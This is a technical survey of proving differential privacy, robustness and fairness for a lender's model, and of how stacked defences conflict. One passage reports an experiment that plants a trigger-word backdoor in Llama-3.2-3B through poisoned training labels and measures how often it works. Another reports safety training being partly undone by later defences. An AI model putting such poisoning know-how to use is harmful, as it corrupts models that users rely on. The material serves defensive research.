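$$z_1=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2), \qquad z_2=\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2)$$

For $u_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.1$, the Box-Muller transform gives 0.95 and 0.69. Multiplying them by $\sigma C$ gives the noise for two weights. The proof covers the whole calculation, including the logarithm and the cosine.

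Bell and colleagues avoid these functions by using a public binary tree with a noise value at each leaf. Secret random bits, again combined from both sides, determine whether to go left or right at each branch. In a tree with the four leaves −1, 0, 0 and 1, two bits give 0 half the time and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each. The noise from a deeper tree comes close to a bell curve, and the small remaining error adds slightly to $\delta$. The proof processes every branch to hide the path taken. Proving one noise value takes 0.15 milliseconds when the standard deviation is 1.

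*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) lets the lender produce the proof alone by replacing the regulator's random number with a hash of the lender's commitment and details of the training run. But a lender could still try many values of $k$ in private and publish only the commitment that leads to the most convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that their design prevents this, but also recommend extra precautions, such as publishing the commitment before training and mixing in public randomness. A regulator should insist on public randomness that appears only after the commitment is published. It should also limit restarts, because a lender that dislikes its seed could otherwise pretend that the run had crashed.

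### Confidential-DPproof

In Confidential-DPproof, the lender commits to its training data, agrees on a seed with the regulator, and proves in zero knowledge that it carried out every step of DP-SGD correctly.

The commitments work only between these two parties. For each secret bit $x$, the lender holds a random tag $M$, and the regulator holds a key $K$ and a global key $\Delta$ such that

$$K = M \oplus x\Delta$$

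The lender would have to guess $\Delta$ to pass off a 0 as a 1. Both sides update their values after each operation, so the regulator can check the final result without seeing the inputs. This is fast, but the regulator has to stay online throughout the proof. A record of the proof would not convince anyone else afterwards, because someone who knows $\Delta$ can make a false value look valid. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) attributes the interactive design and its heavy network traffic to the enormous size of the computation.

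Shamsabadi and colleagues kept the model small by training only a logistic regression on features from a fixed extractor. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they reached 98% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.74$ in about 100 hours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they reached 91% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.55$ in the same time. Stopping earlier saves time and gives a stronger privacy guarantee, but lowers accuracy. After 4 hours, the CIFAR-10 model had reached 80% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 0.18$.

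Proving the gradients takes nearly all of the time. The MNIST run used 55 batches of 4,096 images, or 225,280 gradients, and proving one gradient with 4,096 features took about 1.5 seconds. Proving the noise took 4.6 seconds per step, or about four minutes for the whole run.

The certificate has a gap because the program shuffles the records and cuts them into batches, while the accounting assumes that each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that proving independent sampling would add negligible overhead, so a regulator should ask for it. The proof also doesn't cover changes made to the data before training, such as copying details from Ms Jones's file into other people's records.

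### Checking where the search ended

Bell and colleagues reduced the number of gradients by changing the training algorithm. They start from a 2020 method that trains in phases, each with its own share of the records. For $n$ records there are $k = \lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ phases, and phase $i$ uses $n_i = n/2^i$ records. Each phase has four steps:

1. The lender searches on its own machines for weights that minimise
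$$F_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_i}\Bigl(\sum_{j} \ell_j(w) + \frac{\|w-w_{i-1}\|^2}{\eta_i}\Bigr)$$
where $\ell_j$ is the loss on record $j$ and $w_{i-1}$ are the weights from the previous phase. The second term, called a regulariser, penalises moving far from them. The step size $\eta_i$ shrinks fourfold from one phase to the next.
2. It stops once the gradient of $F_i$ is no longer than $2L/(n_i k)$, where $L$ is the longest gradient that a single record can produce. It then commits to the weights.
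3. It proves in zero knowledge that the gradient at these weights is that short.
4. The two sides generate hidden noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i = 4L\eta_i\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ and add it to the committed weights. The next phase starts from the result.

| Phase, for 60,000 records | Records | Strength of the regulariser | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 8 | 1/4 |
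| 3 | 7,500 | 64 | 1/16 |

The third step saves time because the proof calculates the gradient only at the end point, however many training steps the lender took to get there. The loss must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so the gradient of $F_i$ is close to zero only near the minimum. The proof calculates one gradient per record in each phase, which adds up to one pass over the data for all the phases together.

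The same small gradient guarantees privacy, because the regulariser makes the loss curve upward steeply enough that the committed weights must lie within $L\eta_i/k$ of the exact minimum. Changing one record moves the minimum by at most $2L\eta_i$, so the lender's weights move by at most $2L\eta_i + 2L\eta_i/k$. This is a little more than half of what the noise can hide, so the phase that includes Ms Jones's file uses slightly more than half of $\varepsilon$.

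Her file should not affect the other phases at all, but the regulator cannot tell whether the lender used it in their searches. The original method needed proof that it had not. Bell and colleagues instead made the stopping rule strict enough that it hardly matters. Any two acceptable results of the same phase are at most $2L\eta_i/k$ apart, so each of the other phases can use up at most $\varepsilon/(2k)$. The total is

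$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2k}}_{\text{her phase}} + \underbrace{(k-1)\frac{\varepsilon}{2k}}_{\text{the others}} = \varepsilon$$

Anyone implementing the check should take the limit from the training algorithm, because the paper's listing of the proof protocol leaves out the factor $k$. Without that factor the limit is looser, and with 16 phases the same argument would guarantee only $8.5\,\varepsilon$.

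### What the phased method costs

For MNIST, $n$ is 60,000 and the number of weights $d$ is 784, one per pixel. The method needs 16 phases, 60,000 gradients and 16 × 784 = 12,544 noise values. The fastest known methods with the best theoretical accuracy can need on the order of $d \times n$ noise values, which is about 47 million here. Proving each value takes 0.15 milliseconds, so 47 million would take about two hours, while 12,544 would take about two seconds.

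The whole proof took Bell and colleagues about 3 hours on a laptop, and a stronger privacy setting added almost no time. Training took less than 20 seconds on an older GPU because it happens outside the proof. In a separate test on another laptop, the estimated time rose from 5.5 hours with both parties on one machine to 6.9 hours over a simulated 100-megabit internet connection.

The drop from 100 hours to 3 overstates the improvement. The number of gradients fell by a factor of about 3.8, from 225,280 to 60,000. (The paper reports a factor of more than four because it gives the first figure as 255,280.) Much of the remaining difference arises because the phased method was tested on 784 pixels, while Confidential-DPproof used nearly 4,000 features. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of features, so the phased method would take about 14 hours with 4,000. Noise already accounted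 for only a tiny part of the proving time in Confidential-DPproof, which needed just 55 sets of it.

A lender with 200,000 loan files and 50 features per file could finish in about 35 minutes, if the proportion holds for so few features. But its model would have to be a logistic regression or something similar, because gradient-boosted trees and neural networks do not have convex losses. For images or text, the lender could take features from an existing network and train only a last layer on them. The proof would then cover only that layer, so the existing network should not have been trained on the same customers' data.

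The trained model's accuracy is less certain. In theory it is close to the best possible for a given $\varepsilon$, but Bell and colleagues leave a practical comparison with DP-SGD to future work. They also leave open how to prove that the lender tuned its settings privately. If the lender trained twenty versions and released the best, a proof for that version would not account for what the choice revealed about the training data.

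In theory, anyone could check the proof, because the regulator's random bits can come from a public source, such as the NIST beacon, which publishes 512 bits every minute. The lender's random bits still keep the noise secret. However, the software that Bell and colleagues tested uses the same kind of two-party commitments as Confidential-DPproof, so only the regulator that takes part can check the proof.

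The same approach can prove that a lender has removed a customer's data from a model. The lender retrains briefly without her record, then proves that the gradient on the remaining records is close to zero and that the lender added the right noise. This requires computing one gradient per remaining record and adding noise once, but it works only if the loss is strongly convex, meaning steep enough on all sides of the minimum.

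### Zero-knowledge proofs for deep networks

VeriDP applies proofs of DP-SGD training to neural networks. The lender proves each training step separately and folds each new proof into the previous one, so the final proof stays at about 4 kB and takes a few milliseconds to check. Anyone can check it without having been online during training.

The lender's work still grows with every record and every step. The table shows the time to prove training on 20 batches of 32 images, using one processor core. The last column scales these times up to one pass over the full dataset.

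| Network | Parameters | Proving 640 images | One full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 101,770 | 53 s | 1.4 hours |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 421,642 | 3.6 min | 5.7 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 86 min | 4.7 days |

Training usually takes many passes over the data, and the longest ResNet-18 test covered only 3,200 images. The times look manageable for a small network on tabular data.

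The protocol needs more work before a regulator could rely on it. It proves that every record in a batch belongs to the committed dataset, but the published steps don't check that the lender drew the batch at random, which the privacy accounting depends on. The published protocol also lists the weights from the previous training step among its public inputs, which a lender with a secret model could not accept.

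### Training in protected hardware

A TEE can run DP-SGD as ordinary code and sign a report that identifies the program, the dataset and the resulting model. Whoever approves the program should check its source of randomness as carefully as its clipping. Most training scripts let the user set the random seed. If the approved program did too, the lender could try seeds until it liked the result and still get a valid signature. The program should therefore draw its seed inside the TEE, with no way for the lender to set it. The lender could still run the program many times and keep the best model, so the regulator also needs a record of all the runs.

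The speed of protected training depends on the GPU. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, only very recent GPUs such as NVIDIA's B200 fully support it. The H100 slows it down by encrypting data on the way to and from the processor, and older GPUs have no protection. In the paper's tests on language models, training entirely on a protected main processor took 8 to 9 times as long as ordinary GPU training.

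The paper proposes computing the gradients on an unprotected GPU and checking a random sample of them. The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and the secret seeds. In each step, the GPU computes and clips the gradients and commits to their average. After the GPU commits, the TEE decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to repeat the calculation, and reveals the noise for that step. If the GPU received the noise earlier, it could send a gradient that cancelled it. The checks run in the background while training continues, and the TEE signs nothing until they have all passed.

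With this design, fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models, took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same private training without checks. The tests used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model.

The spot checks have a 99.5% chance of catching a lender that forges 50 steps, but only a 10% chance of catching a single forged step. The GPU and the TEE round differently, so the checks have to tolerate small deviations, which could hide tampering. The protocol limits this by keeping a running total of the deviations. With 95% confidence, any tampering hidden among them has at most roughly the effect of ten forged steps.

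How much damage a few forged steps can do depends on what the lender wants. If it forges $M$ of $T$ steps on a dataset of $N$ records, the paper's worst-case estimate is that $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2-1)}$$

With 100,000 loan files and one forged step in 10,000, the factor is about 2,000. This assumes that the lender uses the forged step to expose one particular person, which would do little for the model's accuracy. A lender that wants a better model would use a gradient averaged over many people, and then the factor can be close to 1.

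To test this second kind of cheating, the researchers trained a separate model without privacy and used forged gradients to pull the official model towards it. Forging 50 steps improved the results by less than one percentage point in five of six tasks and by 2.3 points in the sixth. On the two datasets tested with membership inference attacks, the forged steps caused no measurable extra leakage. Forging more steps can help the attacker more when the privacy settings are weak. At $\varepsilon = 8$, forging 120 steps raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 85%. The 10% checking rate would almost certainly catch that many, but the CIFAR-10 speed tests used rates of 2% and 5% because each check took so much computation. At 2%, 120 forged steps would go undetected about 9% of the time.

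The signed report is therefore good evidence that a lender did not add too little noise to get a better model, provided that someone else guards the machine. It does not prove that the stated $\varepsilon$ holds if the lender is willing to leak one customer's file. Ruling that out requires running all of training inside protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. As of the end of 2026, zero-knowledge systems for DP training have not been shown to handle language model fine-tuning, so developers who fine-tune language models have to rely on protected hardware.

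## Why defences interfere with one another

The mortgage lender needs a model that is robust, private and fair, and each property has a standard defence applied during training. Adversarial training uses altered applications paired with the correct answers, so that the model learns to resist the alterations. Fairness regularisation adds a penalty for treating groups differently, and DP-SGD protects privacy. Researchers designed and tested most such defences one at a time, so the lender can rarely learn from published results what happens when it uses all three.

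A defence can change the model's exposure to a risk it wasn't meant to address, even if the lender uses no other defence. It can also make another defence less effective, which is a conflict. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Measuring the first requires one defence and one attack, while measuring the second requires at least two defences in the same model.

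### How a defence changes an unrelated risk

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, trace the first effect to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. For a record $i$ with features $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

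If models trained with Ms Jones's file predict her outcome correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 40% of the time, her file scores 0.55, the difference between the two rates. Differential privacy limits this score directly. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no record can score above about 0.46.

Defences affect overfitting and memorisation through factors such as the amount of training data and the model's capacity (its number of parameters). Attacks depend on the same factors. To predict how a defence will affect a risk, Duddu and colleagues look up the factors the two have in common. The defence should increase the risk if a shared factor rises with both or falls with both, and reduce it if the factor rises with one and falls with the other.

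The table applies this to adversarial training and membership inference. A feature is "stable" if its link to the outcome holds when the population changes.

| Shared factor | When adversarial training works well | When membership inference works well | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | More | Less | Lower |
| Number of rare classes | Fewer | More | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features | More | Less | Lower |
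| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | More | Less | Lower |
| Difference in behaviour between training records and others | More | More | Higher |
| Model capacity | More | More | Higher |

Four of the six factors suggest that adversarial training lowers the risk, but in experiments the risk rises. Duddu and colleagues reach the correct answer by letting one factor override the others, the difference in the model's behaviour between training records and other records, because inference attacks exploit it. Adversarial training increases this difference by making the model fit each training record together with its surroundings. Their method therefore relies on experts to judge which factor matters most, which is much easier when the answer is already known.

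Defending a model against adversarial examples can greatly increase its privacy risk. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) attacked models trained with six robustness defences and found that all six raised the risk. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, so an attacker that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. The advantage against defended models was up to 4.5 times that against undefended models on face photographs, up to 2 times on pictures of clothing and up to 3.5 times on a set of small photographs.

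The lender can't rule out this risk by checking for overfitting, so a small gap between training and test accuracy is only weak reassurance. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) compared nine membership inference attacks and six defences on six datasets, and found that the level of overfitting did not fully explain when attacks succeed. This fits the idea that memorisation separately affects their success.

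For the lender's three defences, the survey by Duddu and colleagues gives an awkward picture:

| Defence | Errors on altered inputs | Membership inference | Unequal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| DP-SGD | Usually higher | Lower | Higher |
| Fairness regularisation | Higher | Higher | Lower |

Each defence tends to make the other two problems worse. Part of the reason is that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training records, while DP-SGD and fairness regularisation move it closer. When the boundary is closer, a smaller change to an application can reverse the decision. In the last column, the entries for adversarial training and DP-SGD are based on differences in accuracy, and the lender's parity gap may behave differently. The factors also don't explain those two entries, because the only relevant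 factor concerns rare outcome classes, and people in a minority group need not belong to a rare class.

### Two predictions and some newer measurements

Duddu and colleagues listed 14 interactions that nobody had studied, and tested their method on two for which they already had code.

Fairness training was predicted to make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output, because it makes the outputs for different groups more alike. On census records with ten features, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, but the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 features, reconstruction was already difficult and fairness training made no real difference, so a lender with 50 features per file should not expect any privacy benefit from it.

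The other prediction was that explanations, here scores for how much each feature contributed to a decision, leak the makeup of the training data. An attacker who saw only these scores tried to tell whether women made up half the training data or some other share, and did better than chance for most shares. When the other share was 10%, the attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time with 15 features and 50% to 60% with 35. Larger models leaked more. But the test of model size seems to have used all 42 features, and the attacker was still right 70% to 74% of the time on the largest network, so the effect of the number of features is less clear than the first test suggests.

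Both predictions were right, which is encouraging, but they are only two cases. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring many more, and their first results are less clear. They tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex, which the earlier framework had left open. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex, increases that Waheed and colleagues consider too small to matter. On face photographs, the results for race and sex moved in opposite directions, and adversarial training had not produced a very robust model.

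Waheed and colleagues also found that removing outliers from the training data did little to stop an attacker from copying the model. Removing 40% of the census records cut the model's accuracy from 84.6% to 77.6%, but the attacker's copy still matched its output 99% of the time. They conclude that the size and direction of an interaction depend so much on the data, model and settings that developers have to measure it. Measuring it only partly solves the lender's problem, because Amulet cannot yet apply two training defences to the same model.

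### Predicting whether two defences conflict

With ten defences there are 45 possible pairs, and testing each one means training several models. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, therefore propose Def\Con, a short procedure that predicts conflicts without training anything. It starts from a simpler rule, which treats two defences as compatible if they act at different stages: on the data before training, during training, or on the finished model and its answers. Def\Con adds two causes of conflict that this rule ignores. It takes the defences in the order in which the developer applies them:

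1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or every training record? If so, it is likely to override the earlier one, and they conflict. If not, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness in the model? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence suppress that weakness? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

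Steps 3 and 4 matter for defences such as watermarks, some of which rely on a deliberately planted backdoor.

Suppose the lender uses fairness regularisation and then explains each decision to the applicant. The first acts during training and the second afterwards, so the lender goes from step 1 to step 3. Fairness regularisation doesn't make use of a weakness, so the two are compatible. In a test on face photographs, the difference in error rates between the sexes was 28 percentage points without any defence, 11 with fairness regularisation and 13 with both. The gap between the last two figures is within the variation between runs, as expected, since the explanations leave the model unchanged.

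Suppose the lender starts with adversarial training, then adds DP-SGD. Both act during training, so step 2 applies. DP-SGD updates the whole model, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Duddu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained for robustness and privacy at once generalised worse to new data.

### How good the predictions are

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con's predictions with eight pairs from earlier studies and 30 that they tested themselves. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did worse than it did alone on at least one of two image datasets. Because most pairs are compatible, they used balanced accuracy:

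$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{compatible pairs recognised}}{\text{all compatible pairs}}+\frac{\text{conflicts recognised}}{\text{all conflicts}}\right)$$

| Pairs | Method | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 known | Different stages | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
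| 30 new, after tuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| 30 new | Different stages | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The score rose from 81% to 86% because one apparent conflict disappeared under new settings. The simple rule is a weak baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50%, and Def\Con clearly beats that too. But in 13 of the 30 new pairs, at least one defence changes neither the data nor the model, which makes a conflict unlikely from the start.

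Def\Con's errors on the new pairs were all missed conflicts, the more dangerous kind of error. The worst conflict arose when Duddu and colleagues followed adversarial training with pruning, which removes some of the model's weights to disable backdoors. Robust accuracy fell from 77% to 46% on pictures of clothing and from 37% to zero on faces, and no setting they tried solved the problem. They suspect that some of the weights that store backdoors also provide robustness. Def\Con missed the conflict because it checks for overriding only within a stage. Extending that check to later stages would have caught it, but would also have rejected fairness regularisation followed by pruning, which worked.

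The evaluation also left out the pairs that matter most to the lender. Adversarial training, DP-SGD and fairness regularisation all act during training, so Def\Con predicts a conflict between any two of them. Duddu and colleagues excluded all ten pairs of this kind because there is no standard way to apply two such defences without modifying them. Step 2 did not predict a conflict for any of the 38 pairs in the two tests. The lender can treat the prediction as a warning, but its accuracy has not been measured.

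Def\Con has also had little testing beyond images. Duddu and colleagues tried to repeat the work on census records, the closest match to loan files, but only four of their eleven defences carried over. That left two pairs to test, and both were compatible, as predicted.

### Whether checking pairs is enough

Def\Con checks three or more defences in pairs. If several act at the same stage, it looks for an order in which no defence conflicts with the next. Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three defences and concluded that three can work together. One combination used fairness regularisation, pruning and explanations on face photographs. The difference in error rates was 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for fairness regularisation alone, and the backdoor almost never worked.

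These tests can't show how often checking defences in pairs fails, because Duddu and colleagues built the combinations from pairs that had already worked. But one result suggests that it can fail. On pictures of clothing, the error of the explanations was 0.12 when they were the only defence, 0.22 with adversarial training, and 0.96 when a watermark was added as a third defence.

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested far more combinations, about 700, including many with more than two defences. It surveyed 35 defences and got 11 to work in a common framework. The result depended on the stage at which each defence acts and on the order of defences within a stage. A developer who has checked a set of defences in one order should therefore not assume that the same set works in another.

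Order matters for language models too, where developers often add a defence to a model that already has one. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied six defences for safety, privacy and fairness to six models, two at a time and in both orders, which gave 144 cases. If $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the levels of the first risk at the start, after the first defence and after the second, the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one undoes is

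$$\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_0-S_1}$$

Safety training reduced the rate of harmful answers in one small Llama model to 46.7%. Making the model unlearn certain facts to protect privacy then raised the rate to 51.0%, which undid 23% of the benefit. In a small Gemma model, unlearning undid 70% of the benefit of safety training, but in a larger Gemma model it reduced the rate of harmful answers further.

In 57 of the 144 cases, the second defence worked but undid part of the first one's benefit. This count includes tiny losses, but in 31 of the 57 the loss was at least a tenth of the benefit. Meng and colleagues ran each case only once, so a repeat might give a different count. The clearest pattern was that adversarial safety training, in all 12 cases where it followed a fairness defence, undid 19% to 72% of that defence's benefit.

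Def\Con wasn't built for language models, but its second step would predict a conflict in all 144 cases, because each of these defences changes the whole model. By that measure, most of its predictions would be wrong. Checking pairs takes little compute and can find combinations worth trying, but the developer still has to test the complete set in the order it will apply them.

### Training for several goals at once

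If two defences conflict, the developer can modify them and train for both goals together. For accuracy and fairness, this can mean minimising

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. Adding differential privacy takes more care. The gap depends on customers' records, so measuring it during training uses up some of the privacy budget. One method that Duddu and colleagues describe avoids this by estimating the gap on public data. Other methods adjust how DP-SGD clips gradients so that it does less harm to smaller groups, or give those groups more weight in adversarial training.

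For the lender, this is probably a better approach than running three unmodified defences one after another. It is also harder, because each method suits particular defences and sometimes only particular models, and no method in the survey had combined more than two defences. Some conflicts remain even with the best method. Duddu and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that a yes-or-no classifier cannot be private, fair and highly accurate all at once.

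Meng and colleagues tried a modification of this kind on language models. They identified internal changes that the first defence relied on and penalised the second defence for reversing them. In six cases where the defences conflicted, this reduced the damage to the first defence while the second still worked.

Someone still has to decide how much of one property to give up for another. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) argues that people should make this choice at set points in development, because optimisation alone cannot settle what is fair or acceptable. To choose sensibly, they need to see how each setting affects each property.

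Waheed and colleagues measured such a trade-off between privacy, accuracy and resistance to poisoned training data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted a meaningless word into some of the examples and gave those examples a false label, so that the word would later trigger the wrong answer. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

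| Poisoned examples | Without DP-SGD | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on normal reviews was about 96% without DP-SGD, 94% with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 88% to 90% with $\varepsilon = 1$. The stricter setting lowered accuracy by another four to six percentage points and barely helped against the backdoor. A developer worried only about poisoning would do better with $\varepsilon = 8$, but one that has promised its customers strong privacy may have to accept the lower accuracy that comes with $\varepsilon = 1$.

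The protection against 67 poisoned examples was measured experimentally and goes well beyond what differential privacy guarantees. The guarantee weakens as the group of records grows, and for 67 records the effective $\varepsilon$ is 67 times as large as for one. Even if $\varepsilon = 1$ for a single record, the guarantee for 67 records is far too weak to rule out a successful attack.

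## How combined defences and proofs of properties affect each other

The lender must also prove that the finished model has the properties it claims. Defences and proofs can interfere with each other because both depend on the model's weights. A defence may erase traces that a proof relies on, or change the model after the lender has collected its evidence. A proof system can also restrict which models the lender can train.

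### When a defence removes what a demonstration relies on

Researchers have measured this problem for proofs of ownership, which a lender might need if a rival copied its model. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested three ways to recognise a copied model or the unauthorised use of a dataset:

- A watermark, for which the owner trains the model on 100 out-of-place images with random labels. Only a copy should reproduce those labels.
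- Radioactive data, for which the owner slightly alters a tenth of the training images. A model trained on them has a lower error on the altered images than on the originals.
- Dataset inference, which leaves the model unchanged and tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training records differently from other records.

They combined each of these with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 3$ and with adversarial training, and trained over 1,000 models. Each cell in the table gives results for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, in that order.

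| Mechanism | Alone | With DP-SGD | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: labels reproduced | 97%, 99%, 97% | 36%, 30%, 12% | 99%, 99%, 97% |
| Radioactive data: difference in error | 0.284, 0.191, 0.202 | 0.091, 0.110, 0.190 | 0.001, 0.000, 0.003 |
| Dataset inference: p-value | below $10^{-30}$ | at most $10^{-30}$ | at most $10^{-30}$ |

DP-SGD suppresses the watermark because the model has to memorise 100 unusual images, and DP-SGD limits what it can learn from any one of them. Radioactive data survive DP-SGD because many altered images push the model in the same direction. Def\Con wrongly predicted that DP-SGD and radioactive data would conflict. Adversarial training, however, removes radioactive marks, which are small adversarial changes. It leaves the watermark intact, but adding the watermark reduced the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy from 95% to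 88% on digits, from 69% to 51% on clothing and from 82% to 65% on photographs.

Szyller and Asokan counted a watermark as failed if the share of its labels that the model reproduced fell by more than 30 percentage points. That may be too strict for a court. The digit model still reproduced 36 of 100 random labels. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match that many or more about three times in a trillion, so the watermark would still be strong evidence. The photograph model reproduced only 12, and an unrelated model would match that many or more about 30% of the time, so its watermark is worthless as evidence. But DP-SGD had also cut that model's accuracy to 38%, so few people would want to steal it.

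Weaker settings didn't resolve most of the conflicts. Training on the watermark's images with ordinary updates and using DP-SGD only for the real data worked better, restoring the watermark to 97% on digits, 99% on clothing and 67% on photographs. A similar change did little to resolve the conflicts with adversarial training.

Dataset inference did not conflict with either defence, but it can wrongly flag an independently trained model as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split a set of photographs in half and trained a separate model on each half. The test flagged the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of $10^{-12}$, although the two shared no training images. A lender whose applicants resemble a competitor's should not rely on this test.

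These conflicts can also affect people outside the company. If the lender buys marked data and uses it for adversarial training, it erases the vendor's evidence, perhaps without knowing the data was marked. Szyller and Asokan recommend that vendors tell customers in advance which training methods would destroy the marks.

Property inference, which a regulator might use to estimate the share of women in the training data from the model's weights, also relies on a leak. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) explains that differential privacy doesn't stop it, because differential privacy hides each person's contribution but not facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of women. Duddu and colleagues even expect their attestation method to work better on models trained with differential privacy, provided the regulator knows the privacy settings.

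The regulator needs the settings because its shadow models should resemble the lender's model. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) measured the effect of a mismatch on census data with a related attack that uses a model's outputs. The attack identified the right training distribution 86.9% of the time when the attacker's models had a similar capacity to the target, and 72.7% when they did not. When the attacker used linear models against a two-layer network, accuracy fell to 56.6%, close to guessing. By the same reasoning, a regulator with ordinary shadow models should expect more errors on a model that the lender has adversarially trained, pruned or rounded. The regulator therefore has to apply the lender's defences to its shadow models, which requires the lender to disclose them.

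### Evidence that no longer describes the model

Suppose the lender trains with DP-SGD, fine-tunes the model adversarially on the same loan files, adjusts the approval cut-offs to narrow the parity gap, and then rounds the weights to make the model cheaper to run. We can work out how each step affects the earlier evidence from the definitions alone, without an experiment.

After DP training, the lender has a model with hash $H_0$ and a proof that training satisfied $\varepsilon = 1$. The lender also measures the model's parity gap and certifies the robustness of some decisions.

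**Adversarial fine-tuning.** The new weights have the hash $H_1$, so the lender has to measure the gap and certify the decisions again. The privacy claim remains true of $H_0$. But if the lender fine-tuned with ordinary updates, the claim is void for $H_1$ because the model may have memorised Ms Jones's file during the second round of training, and no measurement of $H_1$ can restore the claim.

If the lender also uses DP-SGD for the fine-tuning, with another $\varepsilon = 1$, the two guarantees add up to $\varepsilon = 2$, and the values of $\delta$ add up too. The lender must treat all altered versions of Ms Jones's file as one record. Duddu and colleagues describe a method that does this by averaging the gradients of the versions before clipping. If the lender clipped the gradients of ten versions separately and added them up, her file could have ten times the influence that the accounting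 assumes.

New cut-offs change the decisions but not the weights, so the lender has to measure the gap and accuracy again. If it kept the scores from the last measurement, it only has to recount the approvals. The privacy claim still holds if the lender chose the cut-offs using public data or the regulator's test set. If it used the loan files, it has to account for that use in the privacy claim as well.

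Some robustness certificates may still be useful after the lender changes its cut-off. In the small network from the earlier example, CROWN showed that the approval score stays at least 0.5 above the cut-off. If the lender raises the cut-off by 0.3, the score is still at least 0.2 above it, but if the lender raises it by 0.6, the certificate no longer guarantees approval. The lender can prove such a margin with PANDA, because the general claim that Zhong and colleagues certify includes a public limit that need not be zero. A lender that expects to adjust its cut-offs should therefore prove the largest margin it can.

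Separate cut-offs for men and women can also invalidate a certificate of individual fairness. If women need a score of 0.58 and men 0.62, an applicant with a score of 0.60 gets a different decision depending on the sex stated in the application.

After the model's weights are rounded, the privacy claim still holds if the rounding depends only on the weights. Some methods also choose the scale by running sample records through the model, and if those are customers' files, the lender has to account for their use in the privacy claim. Robustness certificates still hold if their margin exceeds the largest effect that rounding can have anywhere in the certified region. The lender has to prove a limit on that effect, because testing a few inputs is not enough. The lender also has to measure the parity gap again.

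| After this step | Privacy claim | Parity gap | Robustness certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP training | $\varepsilon = 1$ | Measure | Certify |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | $\varepsilon = 2$ with DP-SGD, otherwise void | Measure again | Certify again |
| New cut-offs | Survives if chosen without customers' files | Measure again | Survive if the margin is large enough |
| Rounding | Survives if based only on the weights | Measure again | Survive if the margin is large enough |

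Even where the privacy claim still holds, the regulator sees a new hash and needs evidence linking it to the old one. Otherwise, the lender could present an unrelated model as the rounded version of a private one. A program in a TEE could provide this evidence by reading the model with hash $H_1$, rounding it and signing a statement with both hashes.

### Whether further defences use up privacy

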